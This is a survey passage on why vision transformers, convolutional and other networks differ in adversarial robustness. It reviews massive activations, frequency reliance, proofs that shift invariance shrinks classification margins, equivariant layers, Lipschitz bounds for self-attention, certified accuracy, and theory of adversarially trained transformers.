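A recent alternative explanation of robustness involves massive activations instead of frequency. These are a few internal values that, in some networks, become orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that these values appear during long training at about the same time as robustness to AutoAttack. On photographs, they used an attack radius of 0.0025, a little over half a grey level.

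Their explanation starts from neurons with ReLU, which switch on or off when their input crosses zero. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from the layer's input $h$ to that switching point is

$$\frac{|w\cdot h + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

If one entry of $h$ is very large and the neuron gives it enough weight, the distance is large, and a small perturbation won't flip the neuron. The network then behaves almost linearly around the image. This alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because a linear function can be steep enough for a small perturbation to change the label. The proof also doesn't cover attention or normalization.

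Fahradyan and colleagues tested the link by setting the four largest activations in a small transformer to zero. The share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.84% to 21.88%. Zeroing four random activations instead lowered it only to 38.75%. Zeroing the largest activations also reduced clean accuracy from 71.88% to 59.38%, so it damaged the network generally and not just its robustness.

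Large activations appeared in a ResNet-18 as well as in transformers, but the researchers had removed the ResNet's batch normalization because earlier work found that it prevents this late gain in robustness. Standard ResNets have batch normalization, and the layer normalization in transformers did not stop the effect. That difference might contribute to the gap between released checkpoints, but the study did not compare the two families under matched training or measure frequencies.

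### Where frequency and robustness come apart

Frequency reliance probably explains part of the robustness gap at very small perturbation radii, because convolution makes high-frequency features easier to learn and small perturbations corrupt those features most. However, no experiment here shows that shifting an architecture's reliance to lower frequencies raises its accuracy under a strong attack, and several networks rely on lower frequencies without being correspondingly robust.

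Benz and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer's accuracy on filtered images followed the pattern of convolutional networks rather than that of transformers. Yet PGD at 0.3 grey levels succeeded on 63.4% of images for Mixer-B/16, slightly less often than for a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data and far less often than for ResNet-50. The Carlini–Wagner attack, however, needed almost the same perturbation for Mixer-B/16 as for ResNet-50.

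In Kim and colleagues' tests, phase attacks worked best on Swin, as they did on the original transformers. Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, however, Swin was more fragile than ordinary ResNets.

DeiT-S also fits the hypothesis poorly. Training it to imitate a convolutional network's answers made it respond to attacks more like a ResNet, with pixel attacks working better than phase attacks. When Kim and colleagues tested a version without this training, phase attacks worked better. If the ResNet-like response reflects a greater reliance on high frequencies, the version trained by imitation should be about as fragile as a ResNet. But in Shao and colleagues' tests, it kept 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001, more than three times as much as ResNet50-32x4d.

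## What has been proved about shift invariance, equivariance and attention

Experiments on trained networks rarely show whether an architectural assumption causes fragility or only accompanies it, but a proof can show this for a model simple enough to analyse. The clearest such proof concerns shift invariance, which convolutional networks get largely from sharing weights and then pooling over all positions. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge et al., 2021) proves that shift invariance can shrink the margin, and with it the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The proof uses only circular shifts, so no pixels are lost at the edges.

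### One white dot and one black dot

Their example has two classes with one image each. Both images have a grey background (value 0), and one has a white pixel (value 1) where the other has a black pixel (value −1). A linear classifier gives an image $x$ with $d$ pixels the score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, and chooses a class by whether the score exceeds a threshold. The margin is the gap between the lowest score in one class and the highest in the other.

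Without shift invariance, the classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. The white dot then scores 1 and the black dot −1, so the margin is 2. A shift-invariant classifier must also recognize the dots everywhere else. A white dot at position $i$ scores $w_i$ and a black dot there scores $-w_i$, so the margin is twice the smallest weight. Since the squares of the $d$ weights add up to 1, the smallest weight is at most $1/\sqrt d$, which gives

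$$\text{margin} = 2\min_i w_i \le \frac{2}{\sqrt d}.$$

Equal weights reach this limit, giving a margin of 0.071 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels and 0.0089 for one of 224 by 224 pixels.

With equal weights, the score is the sum of the pixel values divided by $\sqrt d$, so it depends only on average brightness. An attacker can fool this classifier by darkening every pixel of the white-dot image by slightly more than $1/d$, which outweighs the dot's contribution to the sum. In a 28-by-28 image, this is about a sixth of a grey level per pixel. To fool the classifier that uses only the dot's pixel, the attacker has to erase the dot.

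The general theorem covers any two classes. Let $x^s$ be the image $x$ shifted by $s$ positions. Over all $d$ shifts, every pixel value visits every position once, so the average score is

$$\frac1d\sum_{s} w\cdot x^s = b(w)\,b(x), \qquad b(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_i.$$

The quantity $b(x)$ is the average brightness multiplied by $\sqrt d$. Suppose $x_2$ belongs to the class with the higher scores and $x_1$ to the other. Some shift of $x_2$ scores no more than the average over all its shifts, and some shift of $x_1$ scores no less than the average over its own. The margin is therefore at most $b(w)\,(b(x_2)-b(x_1))$. Because $w$ has length 1, $b(w)$ is at most 1, with equality only when all the weights are equal. The best shift-invariant linear classifier therefore classifies by average brightness, and no such classifier can separate two classes whose ranges of average brightness overlap.

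Average brightness is also the lowest spatial frequency. A single dot spreads its energy equally over all $d$ frequencies, so the classifier can use only $1/d$ of it. The uniform darkening that fools the classifier also has the lowest frequency. Relying on low frequencies therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, contrary to what the frequency explanation might suggest.

The shift-invariant classifier has a smaller margin, but it still classifies the images correctly when the dot moves. A classifier that looks at a single pixel is robust on its two training images, but it can't classify shifted ones because it gives a dot anywhere else a score of 0, halfway between the classes.

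### The extension to wide networks

Real convolutional networks are not linear. Singla and colleagues extended the result to them with the neural tangent kernel, a theory in which a network of infinite width behaves like kernel regression. Kernel regression classifies a new image $z$ by adding up its similarities to the training images, each multiplied by a learned weight. For a fully connected network with two layers and ReLU, the similarity is

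$$k(z,x)=\frac1\pi\Big(2\,(z\cdot x)(\pi-\varphi)+\|z\|\,\|x\|\sin\varphi\Big),$$

where φ is the angle between the two images.

The training set is again one image $x$ and its negative $-x$, like the two dots. By symmetry, the two training images get opposite weights, so the prediction depends only on $k(z,x)-k(z,-x)$. Replacing $x$ with $-x$ changes the angle from φ to π − φ, which has the same sine, so the sine terms cancel and the difference is $2\,(z\cdot x)$. The fully connected network is therefore a linear classifier with the full margin of 2 on the dots.

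In the convolutional network, the similarity averages $k$ over all pairs of windows from the two images. With windows of $q$ pixels, the same cancellation gives

$$K(z,x)-K(z,-x)=\frac{2q}{d^2}\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

Only the sum of the pixel values matters, so the margin for the dots is again $2/\sqrt d$.

The proof assumes infinite width, two layers, no bias terms, normally distributed initial weights, and circular convolution followed by global average pooling. It also requires an invertible kernel matrix, which rules out training images whose values sum to zero. The most restrictive assumption is that the training set consists of two opposite images, because the cancellation works only in that case. With more varied training images, the network is generally not linear, and the theorem doesn't give its margin.

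Ordinary finite networks trained on the two dots nevertheless behaved as predicted. It took an $L_2$ perturbation of nearly 1 to fool the fully connected network and about $1/\sqrt d$ to fool the convolutional one. These distances are half the margins because an attacker has to cross only half the gap.

### Tests on trained networks

Singla and colleagues then looked for the same effect on real datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they compared fully connected networks with networks that had one convolutional layer and global average pooling. Clean accuracy was similar, but the fully connected networks kept more accuracy under 10-step PGD, especially at large radii. They measured shift invariance by consistency, which is how often a network gives the same answer after a random shift. The fully connected networks had a consistency of only 16% to 21% on these small images.

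That comparison changes locality as well as shift invariance. A better-controlled experiment used one convolutional layer with 1,000 kernels of 28 by 28 pixels, the same size as the MNIST images. Without padding, each kernel fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Circular padding lets the kernels slide over more positions and makes the network more shift invariant.

| Padding in pixels | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
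|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (%) | 18.06 | 18.08 | 15.13 | 21.67 | 29.83 | 38.40 | 71.45 | 97.80 |

The networks with higher consistency were less robust. Locality can't be the reason, because none of these kernels is local. This is the best evidence that shift invariance itself can reduce robustness in a trained network, but the images were simple digits and PGD was the only attack. Differences in logit size could have made it weaker against some of the networks.

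The evidence from larger networks is less controlled:

- On SVHN, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attacks.
- On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an early convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers, had a consistency of 34.79%, and a sparse fully connected network had 29.18%. Five ResNets were all above 75%. The ResNets had higher clean accuracy but lost accuracy faster as the attack grew stronger.
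- On ImageNet, AlexNet had a consistency of 78.11%, while the other convolutional networks were above 85%. AlexNet was also the most robust of them.

AlexNet also differs from a ResNet in depth, size and normalization. Singla and colleagues included VGG networks without batch normalization to check whether it explained the difference in robustness. These networks were still more shift invariant and less robust than AlexNet.

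They also tested two vision transformers and two ResNets, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. The transformers were more robust and had lower consistency, at 83.51% for ViT-B/16 and 78.06% for ViT-B/32, compared with 87.23% and 88.31% for the ResNets. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the lack of built-in shift invariance explains the transformers' robustness. However, ViT-B/16 had learned to be almost as consistent as the ResNets, and four networks are too few to separate this factor from the other differences between the families. Built-in shift invariance also can't explain the 39-point spread among Shao and colleagues' four ViT-B/16 checkpoints, or the nine points that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 gained from GELU.

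### Waves and stripes

Shift invariance doesn't always reduce adversarial robustness. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In one, each class contained $n$ random signals orthogonal to one another. In the other, the signals were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation that fooled each network.

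| Signals and network | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The convolutional network was 2.5 to 3.4 times as fragile as the fully connected network on random signals, but two to three times as robust on waves. Shifting a random signal produces signals that point in many other directions, so a shift-invariant network has to give the same output for a much larger set of inputs, whereas shifting a wave produces only another mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency.

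The waves also show that a trained network can behave very differently from the linear classifiers the theorem covers. Every wave averages to zero, so a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate the two classes. The convolutional network separated them comfortably, presumably because its nonlinear layers can detect which frequencies are present wherever the peaks fall.

Singla and colleagues also tested whether the number of directions matters in itself. They gave all signals in a class a shared component of strength $p$, which guarantees a margin of at least $\sqrt2\,p$, and trained only fully connected networks. As $n$ rose from 50 to 200, the distance to an adversarial perturbation fell from 0.106 to 0.060 with $p=0$, but only from 0.181 to 0.170 with $p=0.3$. The margin therefore predicted robustness better than the number of directions did. They call their explanation tentative,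 and the experiment did not control the margin between all shifted copies, which is the margin that would apply to a convolutional network.

Benz and colleagues ran a similar test that included a transformer. Each class was a single 224-by-224 image of a black stripe on grey, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They trained three networks of nearly equal size and measured the $L_2$ perturbation needed by Carlini–Wagner and DDN, two attacks that search for small perturbations.

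| Network | Parameters (millions) | Carlini–Wagner | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 4.59 | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| Vision transformer | 4.88 | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The attack added stripes in the other class's direction all over the image when it targeted the convolutional network. It added mainly one stripe in the centre, where the training stripe had been, for the fully connected network, and square blocks for the transformer. A shift-invariant network responds to a stripe anywhere, so an attacker can add many faint stripes instead of one strong one, much as uniform darkening works on the dots.

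The fully connected network was nearly as hard to fool as the transformer under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which suggests that the lack of shift invariance matters more here than self-attention. On the transformer, DDN's perturbations were more than twice as large as Carlini–Wagner's, so DDN missed smaller ones, and Carlini–Wagner may have missed some too. Even the smallest perturbation is large, about twice the $L_2$ size of a 4/255 change to every value in a colour image of these dimensions.

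The linear theorem doesn't explain this result either. If the two stripes have the same width, the images have the same average brightness, so a shift-invariant linear classifier cannot tell them apart. Benz and colleagues describe the link between shift invariance and vulnerability as "vague", which is reasonable for an experiment with two images.

### Rotation and scale

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, and researchers have built layers equivariant to other transformations. A rotation-equivariant layer applies each kernel in several orientations, so rotating the image rotates and rearranges the features in a predictable way. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that such layers make networks more robust without adversarial training.

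Their main theorem concerns the gradient of the correct class's lead over another class. If the network is equivariant and the transformation preserves lengths, this gradient has the same norm for an image and all its transformed copies. The proof also assumes that transforming the image either leaves each class score unchanged or only flips its sign. From this they conclude that equivariant networks have better robustness guarantees.

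The theorem shows only that an image and its rotated copies are equally robust, so they could all be fragile. Circular shifts also preserve lengths, so the theorem applies to the shift-invariant dot classifier. Its gradient is the same for every shifted dot, but its margin is only $2/\sqrt d$.

A second theorem states that the gradient changes little when a perturbation moves an image along the path of its transformed copies, and much more when it moves the image off that path. Adversarial perturbations mostly do not look like rotations, so they mostly move the image off the path, where, according to the proof, equivariance does not constrain the gradient. The rotation layers in the experiments use only the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. Four separate images form no continuous path, so the theorem does not apply to small perturbations of these networks' inputs. For changes of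 scale, which do not preserve lengths, Wang and colleagues offer only an informal argument that averaging over several scales smooths the gradient.

Their experimental results on CIFAR-10 look much stronger than the theory. Under PGD at a radius of 0.03, a ten-layer network with only rotation-equivariant convolutions kept 52.37% accuracy without adversarial training, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 54.0%. At a radius of 0.05, they kept 37.80% and 42.1%, respectively.

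FGSM and PGD are not enough to verify these numbers. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, 50-step PGD reduced an undefended ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at almost the same radius, 0.031. It would be remarkable if changing the layer type nearly matched adversarial training, so a weak attack, gradient masking or a different pixel scale seems a more likely explanation. AutoAttack or a transfer attack could help to test this.

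The advantage also varied with the design. In one test, Wang and colleagues applied perturbations of radius 0.01 to pictures that already had corruptions such as blur or noise. A network with parallel ordinary and rotation-equivariant branches kept 13.59% accuracy on average, compared with 7.28% for the ordinary network. Adding a scale-equivariant branch, which had given the best results on uncorrupted pictures, lowered accuracy to 2.95%. Placing equivariant and ordinary layers one after the other gave 2.76%.

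Earlier work on rotation suggests the opposite. Singla and colleagues report that Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020) used data augmentation to make networks more invariant to rotation, and that both ordinary and rotation-equivariant convolutional networks became less robust as their invariance increased.

The difference between equivariance and invariance may partly reconcile these findings. An equivariant layer keeps information about orientation that an invariant classifier discards, and the theorem about shrinking margins applies only to invariant classifiers. Kamath and colleagues increased invariance, whereas Wang and colleagues mostly added equivariant layers at the start of a network, next to or followed by ordinary ones, so the final answer could still depend on rotation. AlexNet also fits this explanation, because its convolutional layers are largely shift equivariant but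 its fully connected layers let the answer depend on position.

The margin also depends on the number of transformations. If the dot classifier had to be invariant only to the four rotations, a dot away from the centre could land on just four pixels. By the same argument as before, the margin would be $2/\sqrt4=1$ for an image of any size. Invariance to four rotations thus halves the margin, while invariance to all 784 shifts of a small digit image divides it by 28. Benefits elsewhere could outweigh the modest loss from rotations. A direct test would keep the equivariant layers fixed and change only whether the network pools over orientations at the end. Singla and colleagues' padding experiment in effect made this comparison for shifts.

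### Lipschitz constants and certified radii

None of these theorems covers self-attention. Theorists have instead studied how steeply an attention layer's output can change, using the Lipschitz constant. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. Such a constant yields a guarantee. Suppose the correct class leads class $j$ by $g_j(x)$ in the logits, and this lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L_j$ around the image. Then no perturbation smaller than

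$$r=\min_j \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can change the answer. With a lead of 3 and a constant of 10, for example, the network is safe up to a radius of 0.3.

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is easy to find for convolutional and fully connected networks. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, describe the standard bound, which is the product of the largest factors by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector. With activation functions such as ReLU, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, ten layers that each stretch by at most 2 give a bound of 1,024. A lead of 3 then certifies a radius of only 0.003. The true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

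The bound can be so loose that it is a poor guide to which design is more robust. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give GELU a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13. Replacing ReLU with GELU in a plain 50-layer network would multiply the bound by about 450. Yet in Bai and colleagues' experiment, the same replacement made an adversarially trained ResNet-50 considerably more robust.

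### Why attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues proved that ordinary self-attention, which compares tokens by scalar products, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. If token $i$ equals 0, its scalar product with every other token is 0, so it gives all $N$ tokens the same weight. The slope of its output with respect to its own value is then

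$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N,$$

where $a$ is the product of the query and key weights. Take three tokens with the values 0, $t$ and $-t$, and let $a=1$. The slope is 1 for $t=1$, 67 for $t=10$ and 6,667 for $t=100$. A slight increase in the first token moves its attention towards $t$ and away from $-t$, and the farther apart these values are, the more its output changes. Since $t$ has no limit, neither does the slope.

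Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that does have a global Lipschitz constant. It computes attention weights from the distance between tokens instead of their dot product, and it uses the same matrix for queries and keys.

Pixel values, however, lie between 0 and 1, and Kim and colleagues point out that any continuously differentiable function has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the restriction to bounded inputs as no serious limitation in practice. The lack of a global constant therefore means only that a bound for attention must depend on the size of the inputs, not that a vision transformer is more fragile than a convolutional network.

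### Local bounds for attention

Luo and colleagues compare several bounds that hold in a limited region. An earlier one grows with the square of the number of tokens, and a 2024 bound by Castin and colleagues grows only with its square root. Both ignore how a token distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, took this into account. For one attention head with input tokens $X$ and attention weights $P$, their bound on the slope is

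$$\|W_V\|\left(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|B\|\,\max_i\|M(p_i)\|\right),\qquad M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top},$$

where $W_V$ is the value matrix, $B$ combines the query and key matrices, and $p_i$ is the list of weights that token $i$ gives to all tokens. The norms are again the largest stretching factors.

The new part is $M(p)$, which describes how much the softmax reacts to a change in the scores. If $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights, Yudin and colleagues prove that

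$$\|M(p)\|\le p_{(1)}\left(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\right).$$

This gives 0.5 when attention is split equally between two tokens, 0.005 when it is split equally among 196, and 0.02 when one token gets 99% and another 1%. Attention is thus most sensitive when it is split equally between two tokens. In tests of a large vision transformer on 5,000 ImageNet images, the new bound was tighter than the older ones for every head and layer.

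A small slope protects only against small changes. A head that gives nearly all its weight to one token is stable by this measure, but an adversarial patch that draws that weight to itself can still control the head's output.

Yudin and colleagues also added a penalty to the training loss that pushes attention to be either nearly uniform or concentrated on one token. For a ViT-B on CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy from 27.47% to 32.58% under four-step PGD at 2/255, but only from 2.10% to 3.62% under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy fell from 91.05% to 88.83%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a milder version of the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.86% to 11.95%. The slope of attention therefore affects robustness somewhat, but controlling it leaves the network almost as easy to fool. The larger gain under PGD may mean that the flatter softmax partly masks the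 gradients that PGD uses.

These bounds can't be used to rank transformers against convolutional networks, because they are upper limits whose distance from the true slope can differ between architectures. They apply to one head or layer at a time, and multiplying them across a whole network gives an even looser bound. The certified radius also depends on the gap between the top two logits, which a bound on the slope doesn't provide.

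Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius, combines the lead and the slope. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) collected results for networks designed to have tight Lipschitz bounds. The table shows certified accuracy, in percent, at an $L_2$ radius of 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Network | Main operation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
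|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD LiResNet | Convolution | 78.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 |
| LipShiFT | Shifting some of the feature maps | 65.2 | 35.8 | 28.1 |
| CertViT | Distance-based attention | 33.1 | 9.1 | 2.3 |

CHORD LiResNet, a convolutional network, is clearly ahead of LipShiFT, though each has about 49 million parameters and both used synthetic training images on the two CIFAR datasets. But LipShiFT, which Menon and colleagues present as a transformer, replaces attention entirely, and CertViT replaces ordinary attention with the kind Kim and colleagues designed. The figures in the table also depend on how tightly researchers can currently bound each design, so a low figure may mean a loose bound rather than a fragile network. Shao and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which does not need a Lipschitz constant for the network, and found the transformers ahead.

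### A theory of adversarially trained transformers

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* analyses adversarial training of a simplified transformer. Each artificial image has $M$ tokens. One token carries a signal, which is one of two fixed vectors of length $\|\mu\|$, depending on the class. The other tokens are random noise orthogonal to both signals. The model has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear output. It uses no position embeddings and averages over all tokens. The attacker may change every token by up to τ.

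The theorem assumes tokens with very many dimensions, a small learning rate, suitable initial weights and a strong enough signal relative to the noise. Adversarial training then fits the perturbed training images almost perfectly, and the error on new perturbed images is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-C\,\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $C$ is a constant. If τ is half the length of the signal, the exponent is a quarter of its value without an attack.

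How the model reaches this result depends on the strength of the attack. Under weak perturbations, it learns to attend to the signal, much as in ordinary training. Under moderate ones, the attacks cancel the updates that would direct its attention to the signal, so the attention weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer becomes a linear classifier of the average token. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more training images.

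This linear case resembles the dot example, since averaging over tokens makes the output independent of the signal's position. The signal makes up only $1/M$ of the average token, while an attacker can shift all $M$ tokens in the same direction. The perturbation the model tolerates should therefore shrink as the number of tokens grows. The theorem does not show this effect because it treats $M$ as a constant, but real vision transformers often have 196 or more tokens.

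The theory explains how adversarial training can succeed, and how it can fail to train attention, in one simple transformer. Earlier theory had reached similar conclusions for other two-layer networks. The theory doesn't show whether a transformer or a convolutional network would be more robust, because that would require an analysis of a convolutional network on the same data, with constants precise enough to compare.

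### Convergence of capsule routing

The closest thing to such a theory for capsule networks is a proof that routing converges. Ye and colleagues found a function of the routing weights that dynamic routing lowers with each pass, and concluded that routing approaches a local minimum of that function. The proof assumes that the image is fixed, and therefore that all the votes are too.

An adversarial perturbation changes the votes, so convergence alone does not imply robustness. Routing could converge on both the original and the perturbed image but settle on different digits. The function is also concave, so it can have several local minima under the constraints on the weights, and a small change in the votes might lead routing to a different one. A robustness proof would have to bound how far the output capsules can move when the pixels change, including the effect of the convolutional layers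 and vote matrices that precede routing.
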